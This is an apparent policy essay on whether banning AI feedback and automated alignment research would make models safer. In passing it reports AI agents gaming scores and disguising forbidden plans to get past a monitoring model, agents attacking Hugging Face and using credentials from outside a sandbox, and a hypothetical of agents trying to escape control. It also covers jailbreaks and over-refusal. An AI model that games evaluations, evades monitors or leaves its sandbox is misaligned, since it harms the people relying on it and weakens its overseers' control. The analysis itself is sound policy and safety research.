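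This result is a good objection to some of the enthusiasm for AI feedback, but it gives little support to a ban. The method that matched AI feedback was training models to imitate AI-written answers, which the middle reading also forbids. People would have to write the examples instead, and the researchers suspect that people asked to write answers in bulk often write worse answers than the ones they would choose. For that reason, they warn against extending their result to human feedback. They also measured how well models followed instructions, not how safe the models were.

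The objection matters more at the frontier, where a developer training its best model has no stronger model to act as judge. Lee and colleagues found that when a labelling model no larger than the student judged its summaries, people preferred the student's summaries to the untrained model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% when the judge was much larger. In the helpfulness task, a model improved even when the judge was the same version of itself. So AI feedback can work without a stronger judge. But the researchers didn't test either arrangement on harmlessness, and the 88% in their main result came from a judge much larger than its student.

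Later work has done little to settle these questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still relies on Lee and colleagues for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback, and adds that AI feedback inherits many of the same problems. That suggests nobody has published a much larger replication or a clear reversal. A book with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), describes how AI feedback has spread from replacing preference labels to grading open-ended work against written criteria. Current training therefore looks more like OpenAI's rules than like replacing human labellers with AI ones, and a ban would remove much more than the early experiments tested.

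These experiments also don't cover the strict reading well. The human-trained models in all three comparisons learned through a reward model, so the published results can't show how much safety developers would lose if a ban forbade reward models too.

### AI that searches for its own fixes

By 2026, AI was being used to repair faulty models as well as for labelling. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the whole job. The study, published in August by researchers connected with Anthropic, covered ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts, and vulnerability to jailbreaks and prompt injection.

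For each fault, five agents worked in parallel on a small open model for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five tests, and the agents shared their findings before trying again. They knew the names of the tests but could not see the questions. The score for each test was

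gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

If training raised a model's honesty score from 60% to 90%, for example, it closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the test results with a geometric mean, so a method had to improve the results on every test to score above zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

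The best methods reduced all ten faults, improved results on a test that the agents had never been told about, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents could not copy their own answers or those of any stronger model, so the objection about strong teachers has less force here. The strong model did the research, and most of the methods it produced trained the small model on the small model's own answers, selected or altered according to rules.

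Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety research spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. At the study's rates of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person, running five agents for that long would have cost about $130, not counting the computers that trained the models, while one person working eight hours would have cost $1,200. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%.

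Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison. The people submitted an idea once and could not see how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each fault and kept the best. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also makes the chosen method look better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and random variation had a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score would be about 5 points too high. Luck on that scale can't explain a 65-point gap on deception, but the chance to try again might explain a lot of it. Researchers at frontier companies, with more time and better resources, might also have done better than the participants.

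The researchers started 30 runs from a person's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets did about equally well, which makes the human contribution look less essential. But people had still chosen the faults, built the tests and written the rules, so human direction mattered a great deal before the agents began.

In an early trial of the method on a frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The unfinished version had received some initial safety training but not most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new training methods. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning data set had only about 2,400 examples.

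A supporter of a ban could point out that a small team of people could write 2,400 examples in a few weeks, but the hard part would be knowing which ones to write. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions to find out, and Chen and colleagues note that the audit measured only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

This kind of work is also the most likely to be banned, because even the narrow reading would probably forbid it. If legislators wanted to keep it, even a carefully worded law would need an exemption for automated safety research. The August study is not the only example of such work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes a similar agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with very little human involvement.

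The August study gives good reasons to hesitate over such an exemption. Monitors found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score, but some had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the disguised methods reached the top three on its list. However, the reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a more determined agent could do worse.

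Honest agents could also be wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that in many safety research tasks, success is a matter of judgement and people struggle to check the work. Agents could then make systematic errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice, and a developer would release a dangerous model believing it had fixed the problem. The August study largely avoided this by choosing faults with existing tests. Its success is therefore weak evidence that agents would succeed on faults nobody knows how to measure, which may be the most dangerous.

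### Earlier assistants and the incidents of 2026

Defenders of human-only training can point to models already trained that way. Llama 2-Chat, Meta's 2023 assistant, learned from over 1.4 million human comparisons, and people used it and similar assistants widely without disaster. OpenAI's human-trained model in the 2024 experiment produced almost no disallowed content. These results suggest that people can teach a model to refuse common harmful requests, and that safety training is unlikely to collapse without AI feedback.

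But those assistants mostly wrote short replies that labellers could judge quickly, and they were much less able to do damage. An assistant that recommends an imaginary hacking app has failed, but nobody can use that app to break into a wifi network. The same rate of failure would be far more serious in a model that can write working attack software, so a method that was good enough in 2023 may not be good enough now. A fair comparison would need models of equal capability, which the historical record doesn't provide.

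The opposing evidence from 2026 has the same weakness. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 often used credentials or files from outside its sandbox during tests. Both developers use AI in safety training, so a supporter of a ban could reasonably question how much the automation had achieved.

The misconduct has at least three possible explanations, with different implications for a ban. AI graders may have missed it during training, or even rewarded it because they shared the model's blind spots, in which case human graders might have helped. Another possibility is that training rewarded agents so strongly for finishing tasks that safety training could not counteract this. A ban could make that worse, because ordinary programs could still reward an agent whose code passes its tests, while people would have to read its long transcripts to see how it passed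 them. Or the agents may have become capable of misconduct that was beyond earlier models, regardless of who trained them.

To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need a similarly capable model that had learned safety from people alone. No frontier developer is known to have trained one. Without such a model, the incidents show that current methods are inadequate, but not that human labels would have been better.

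Mythos 5.2 used things from outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5 did, although Anthropic was still using AI in safety training. This is limited evidence that AI involvement doesn't make this kind of misconduct inevitable, even if part of the improvement came from the model suspecting a test.

The most helpful experiment would be for a developer to train two copies of the same unfinished frontier model, one with its usual AI graders and the other with as many human labels as it could collect in the same time, and then give both the same agent tasks. The developer would have to check the results with tests that neither copy had trained on, and have people read a sample of the transcripts. This would be expensive, but much less so than learning the answer after a law had taken effect.

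### Likely changes by type of harm

Until someone runs that experiment, any forecast has to combine the old comparisons with what is known about human labelling and testing. Researchers have compared finished models on common harmful requests and over-refusal, but not on rare failures. For those, the case that human-only training would be less safe rests on a calculation that people can't hold enough conversations to find most of them. Automated researchers wouldn't fully solve that problem either because, as Chen and colleagues point out, they have no target until somebody has built a test for the failure.

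The effect on deception is the hardest to predict. Human labellers tend to approve persuasive wrong answers, and the automated researchers' methods did far better than people's ideas against deception in a small model. But that model had only about 2 billion parameters, and its deception consisted of saying something it "privately knows to be false" under pressure, which is a different problem from a frontier model hiding its intentions over a long task. An AI judge with similar tendencies might also fail to flag such deception, a risk that a human-only rule would at least remove.

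The table gives the likely direction of change for a model of fixed capability under the middle reading. It assumes a large developer that pays for good human labels. The row on rare failures also assumes that the ban covers AI attackers used only for testing.

| Type of harm | Likely change if people did the work alone | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common harmful requests | Little change, and possibly fewer harmful answers if the developer accepts more refusals | Moderate. Three comparisons of finished models disagree, and all used old models |
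| Over-refusal | More, especially after a change of policy | Moderate. One well-designed comparison and Anthropic's earlier experience agree, but better instructions would help |
| Rare failures | More would remain at release | Strong on the limits of human testing, but nobody has compared finished models |
| Misconduct by agents | Probably more, because people could check only a small share of the transcripts | Weak. No comparison exists, and the 2026 incidents fit several explanations |
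| Deception | Probably more of the known kinds, with no clear forecast for well-hidden deception | Weak. The best evidence comes from small models and an uneven contest between people and agents |

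## How developers would respond, and whether the ban would still reduce risk

A ban would likely have two effects that a comparison at fixed capability leaves out. Developers would look for cheaper ways to comply, and their models would probably improve more slowly. A badly trained model might do less harm than a well-trained one does today if it were weaker or fewer people used it.

### What developers would probably do

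No developer has had to comply with such a ban, so any forecast of their behaviour rests on their incentives.

The largest developers would almost certainly buy more human labels, since they can afford them. But most of the extra labels would probably cover chat answers, which people can judge quickly, even though agents can do more damage.

Some developers would also do less safety training, and they would choose which parts to keep based on commercial pressure. Customers notice when an agent deletes their files and will pay to prevent it, but they are much less likely to notice that the model would help a stranger make poison. Developers are therefore most likely to reduce the training that protects third parties, unless the law sets a minimum or makes them liable for the harm.

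Developers could also reduce the number of human labels they need by using blunter refusal rules. For example, they could tell labellers to reject every answer that gives the dose of a medicine, which takes far less judgement than deciding which users should get such an answer. The model would then probably refuse too often, as OpenAI's human-trained model did. Refusals also do little to control agents, because the user's request is usually harmless and the misconduct happens partway through the task.

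Developers could also filter pretraining data more heavily. A model that was never trained on text about a dangerous virus needs less training to withhold information about it. Under the middle reading, a classifier trained on human labels could probably do this filtering. Filtering removes knowledge but does little about tendencies such as flattery or cheating, and an agent that can browse the web may look up the information that was removed.

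Fixed programs could take over some of the checking without needing labels. For example, a program can compare the files an agent opened with the files it had permission to open, and subtract points for each violation. However, *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that such checks need a verifiable correct answer, which most questions of conduct lack. A program also penalises only the violations its author anticipated, so the agent may learn to reach a forbidden file by a route the program doesn't record.

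A narrower product needs less testing. A tutoring assistant that works only in English with one set of tools would need testing on only 60 of the 3,000 combinations in the earlier test plan (20 × 1 × 1 × 3), and 300 attempts at each would take 1,500 hours instead of 75,000. But the largest developers sell general assistants and would be reluctant to give up that market. A narrow product may also run on a general model, so a jailbreak could expose everything the model can do.

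Developers could easily move the forbidden step abroad. A developer could keep its computers at home, send pairs of answers to a subsidiary in a country without a ban, and have a model there choose the better answer in each pair. The 200,000 choices would fit into 25 kilobytes, because each is a single bit. Legislators could also ban imported AI labels, but an inspector would have trouble proving where a label came from.

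Finally, developers could release fewer models. If each version needs 25,000 hours of human testing, cutting releases from six a year to two would save 100,000 hours and give the testers more time with each version. Releasing less often would not stop developers from using stronger models internally. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during the company's own testing, so fewer releases would not have prevented the attack.

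A large developer would probably collect more human labels, make its models refuse a broader range of requests, and use programmed checks. A small developer might not be able to afford the labels and might instead build on a foreign model, even one that had learned from AI feedback.

### How much capability training would slow

The middle and strict readings would also remove AI graders from capability training. For tasks that no program can check, such as explaining a diagnosis, developers increasingly have an AI grader score each answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. One criterion might be that the answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance.

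Better rubrics can considerably improve training. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning scored by rubrics with the same training scored by an AI judge's overall mark. The best rubric version did up to 31% better on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, and 7% better on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. These gains are relative, so 31% would raise a score of 40 to about 52. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta, reports that refined rubrics raised a small model's reward by up to 160%, compared with about 10–20% for earlier rubrics. Reward is the grader's own score, so it is weaker evidence than an outside test, but the model also improved on two outside tests.

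Neither experiment shows what developers would lose without AI graders, because AI judges graded both sides of the comparison. To measure the loss, researchers would need a third group of models graded by humans. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think human grading could turn out better or worse than AI grading. They trained the same small model with five different AI judges and got substantially different scores. Averaging the judges' marks did no better than the best judge alone. Giving more weight to confident judges and discarding answers on which the judges disagreed strongly did better than any judge alone. Careful human graders might therefore do better than a poor AI judge, if the developer could afford enough of them.

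AI judges are far cheaper than people. In *Autorubric* (2026), AI judging for a small training run cost about $12. The run went through roughly 320 requests five times. Even if the model gave only one answer per request each time, a person spending a minute on each answer would have needed about 27 hours, which would cost about $3,400 at the earlier price. The benefit of the training is less clear, because the model's gains on a separate test of following instructions were not statistically significant.

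Under the middle reading, developers could reduce the loss by training a reward model on human grades. Mathematics and programming would lose less than medicine or law, since programs could still check the final answers, but they would still lose something. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work in which combining programmed checks with rubrics beat using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise false reasoning steps in mathematics, which a check of the final answer would miss.

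Removing AI graders could slow progress in bedside manner more than progress in hacking, because a program can often verify whether a hacking exercise succeeded, for instance by checking whether the agent retrieved a secret file. This uneven effect is a problem for supporters of a ban.

A ban on AI doing the research itself would probably slow progress much more. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. Requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of that research by about 2 months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, because research would continue in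 the meantime.

Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, and they concern AI researchers rather than AI graders. They suggest that the narrow reading, which forbids unsupervised AI research but allows AI labels, could provide much of the slowdown with little harm to ordinary safety training. The size of the slowdown would depend on how strictly a regulator defined human direction. If an engineer could approve a week of an agent's work with one click, the narrow reading would slow AI research very little.

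### A simple model of expected harm

The total harm from a model's failures depends on more than how often it fails:

expected harm = number of uses × failure rate × harm per failure

Suppose people use a model a billion times a year, it fails once in 100,000 uses, and the average failure does $1,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. A ban that doubles the failure rate would reduce this only if it also cut the number of uses multiplied by the average damage per failure by more than half.

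| Scenario | Uses | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ban | 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $1,000 | $10 million |
| The failure rate doubles | 1 billion | 2 in 100,000 | $1,000 | $20 million |
| Uses also fall by 30% | 700 million | 2 in 100,000 | $1,000 | $14 million |
| Harm per failure also falls by 30% | 700 million | 2 in 100,000 | $700 | $9.8 million |

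The doubling is an assumption, since nobody has measured how a ban would change a frontier model's failure rate. The formula also leaves out the benefits people lose when they stop using a model or when it refuses a reasonable request. A nurse who can't get a dosage from the model may look it up in a handbook or guess.

### Everyday harms and loss of control

For everyday harms, the failure rate matters most. A model that tells a parent the wrong dose of paracetamol does about the same harm whether or not it can write attack software, and a less capable model may make such mistakes more often. A ban that doubled the rate of these failures would increase the total harm unless use fell by at least half, which seems unlikely when so many people already rely on the models.

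The effect on deliberate misuse is harder to predict. A weak model that complies with a request to design a nerve agent may produce a recipe that doesn't work, so slower progress would reduce the harm from each failure to refuse. But criminals can still get useful help from existing models.

Capability matters more for loss of control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and nobody can stop them. Suppose a developer runs a million agent tasks a day, and the agent tries to escape human control in 1 in 100,000 of them. Safety training that halved this rate would reduce the number of attempts from ten a day to five. Ten attempts a day would do little damage if the agents were too weak to succeed, but even five would be intolerable if a single success could be irreversible.

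This is the best argument for accepting worse safety training, but it works only if the ban keeps models below the dangerous level. A ban that only delays them could increase the risk. Suppose developers that use AI in their safety work have a 10% chance of losing control of their models when the models reach that level, and developers that rely on people alone have a 20% chance. A two-year delay would then reduce the eventual risk only if people used the time to bring the 20% below 10%.

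Some developers also expect to need AI most at that point. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind writes that for sufficiently powerful systems, its approach uses AI capabilities for oversight rather than relying purely on human overseers. A broad ban would remove part of that plan without replacing it.

### Accepting the cost to prevent superintelligence

ControlAI and MIRI would answer that nobody should build those systems. Miotti writes for ControlAI in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down "would do nothing to mitigate the extinction threat". ControlAI says in its American policy brief that it opposes AIs that improve AIs because it wants to prevent "runaway AI development out of human control". People who hold this view would see more bad medical advice from today's chatbots as a real harm, but a small one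 compared with extinction.

In MIRI's plan, Scher and colleagues accept that their proposed agreement would give up the American lead in AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they consider the alternative worse.

Scher and colleagues argue that a short pause may not be enough, even if AI could help make AI safe. They say early human-level systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, while more capable ones would be more dangerous to create. Developers would also need good evidence that those systems either shared human goals or would do useful work under control despite having other goals. The strong results of automated researchers on small models don't refute this argument, because those agents worked on known faults with ready-made tests.

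The reply is a good reason not to rely entirely on automated safety research, but a much weaker reason to stop a model from labelling wifi requests, because such labels do little to bring superintelligence closer. MIRI's own draft relies on limits on computing power and research. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it would prohibit post-training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP, regardless of who supplied the labels, and would let the agreement's technical body authorise specialised runs for narrow safety purposes. Someone can therefore share MIRI's fears without seeing a need for human-only labels. ControlAI's broad sentence about AIs improving AIs is harder to defend on these grounds, unless a regulator reads it narrowly.

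### Whether the line would be too strict or too weak

In October 2024, a critic of *A Narrow Path* objected to "No AIs improving AIs" on practical grounds. The critic thought the condition was meant to prevent an accidental explosion in capabilities and to stop malicious people from using AI to build dangerous models faster. The critic considered the likelihood of such an explosion controversial and thought other measures would deal with malicious actors better. The critic also argued that developers would fight a rule that interfered with their basic work, and that the vague line between major and minor help would give them plenty of opportunity to do so.

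The case for doubting an explosion looks weaker now. In November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told Parliament that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He also said that the UK AI Security Institute believes, but is not certain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Amodei similarly warns about AI systems that help build their successors.

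The practical complaint has held up better, because ControlAI's later bill had to use phrases such as "material autonomy", whose meaning a developer could dispute for years. The critic preferred a plan with a moderate cost to developers, built around control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would still work if a model tried to get around them. That plan would still allow AI feedback, but it would not limit how capable models become, which is part of what ControlAI most wants.

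### A speed limit while safety work continues

Amodei wants to slow capability gains and keep using AI in safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that developers must improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says he believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. In his later essay, he says that well-directed AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against carelessly built ones. On this view, a ban on AI feedback would remove a useful tool to gain a delay that a waiting period could provide.

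Amodei's critics mostly think the delay is too short. Häggström (2026) supposes, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of capability. Anthropic's 14-day wait for each generation would then add at most 84 days. In Lifland's forecasting model, the wait delays the full automation of AI research by only about two weeks. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, and would prefer a pause now, followed by an attempt to negotiate with China.

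The commentator thezvi raises a different problem in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei promises that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but doesn't explain how it would find out that it couldn't. This matters especially for AI feedback, because if AI judges share the model's blind spots, a developer that relies on them could see reassuring results until a disaster. More human checking would help, and a speed limit could give developers time for it, but Amodei's proposal doesn't require them to use the time that way.

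### Capability work under a safety exemption

Any rule that slows capabilities work but exempts safety work gives developers a reason to label their work as safety work. Under Anthropic's wait, for example, much depends on how a project's managers describe its aim.

Suppose an AI grader catches a programming agent that faked its test results. Training on the grader's label makes the agent more honest, and also a better programmer because it now has to write code that works. The developer could truthfully call this safety training. It could say the same about training on every task where the agent might cheat, which would cover most of its capability training.

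Judging exempt training by its effect instead of its aim would help a little. A regulator could test the model's capabilities before and after the training, and reject training that raised them sharply. But this rule would penalize some of the best safety work, since a model that stops cheating may score better on ordinary tasks.

MIRI proposes requiring approval for each monitored training run. The developer would submit its code, data and estimated computing to American and Chinese inspectors, who would both decide whether to approve the run and could pause it later. This would make abuse harder, but it suits a few large runs better than labels that change every week. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a softer rule. Once automated AI research passed a set danger threshold, the government would encourage developers to move resources from that research into safety or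 wider use of existing AI. Officials would still have to decide which projects counted as safety.

Official approval can also create false confidence. Common Dreams reports that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warn that case-by-case approval could become "safety-washing", in which companies carry on as before with a stamp of approval. They are discussing Amodei's whole framework, but the warning applies equally to a safety exemption.

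Some leakage may be tolerable if the law already stops AI from doing research on its own, because labels alone probably speed up progress much less than automated researchers do. An exemption for automated safety researchers would be riskier, since the same agents could do capabilities research with few changes.

### Pausing all advanced development

Some legislators want to stop frontier development outright until there are rules for it. Senator Sanders compares it to a car racing towards a cliff and says, "You hit the brakes." In a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, Casar says that their bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans". The phrase "instead of humans" suggests that he means AI systems replacing human researchers, not AI-generated labels. In *Why we need a moratorium on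 superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt, a member of the House of Lords, supports a moratorium on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be safe and the public strongly supports it.

If a pause stopped frontier models from changing, human labels would no longer go out of date, and labellers could catch up. A developer could spend two years collecting careful judgements about a single model, which would make human-only safety training far more practical.

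On the other hand, people would keep using the existing models during the pause, and attackers would keep inventing jailbreaks. If the pause also prevented retraining, the failure rate would rise. The law would therefore need an exception for repairs, with some way to stop developers from adding new capabilities at the same time.

Politics may prevent a pause anyway. The Sanders–Casar bill had the support of several AI company employees, including an OpenAI safety researcher, but was unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The British government rejected a request from more than 70 MPs and peers to support a ban on superintelligence (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

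### If only one country acts

A British ban would affect Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but leave OpenAI and Anthropic free to train in the United States. An American ban would reach most of the leading developers but not the Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up.

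A ban that slowed American developers without stopping them would use up their lead more gradually. If they progressed at 80% of their former speed while Chinese developers kept to the old American pace, a six-month lead would last about two and a half years (6 ÷ 0.2 = 30 months). Legislators could use that time to negotiate, though Amodei would still object to letting an authoritarian state take the lead.

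Users can switch models much faster than developers can catch up. In the earlier example, suppose 30% of uses move to a foreign model that fails three times as often as the original did before the ban, while the domestic model's failure rate doubles. Expected harm rises from $10 million to $23 million, of which $9 million comes from the uses that moved.

Supporters of a ban want other countries to join. Miotti calls for bilateral agreements and for measures to deter any country from building superintelligence, while Sanders and Casar would add export controls. Hunt argues that even military powers have a reason to agree, because a state that races ahead could lose control of its own weapons. Burnham hopes that the G20, a group of the largest economies, will sign a "Manchester compact" on AI in November 2027. President Trump, however, has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

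Even willing governments would struggle to verify a treaty that required human-only labels. Inspectors can look for large training runs because such runs need thousands of specialised chips. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. But a model could probably label 200,000 pairs of answers on a smaller cluster, and the resulting file would look the same as one made by people.
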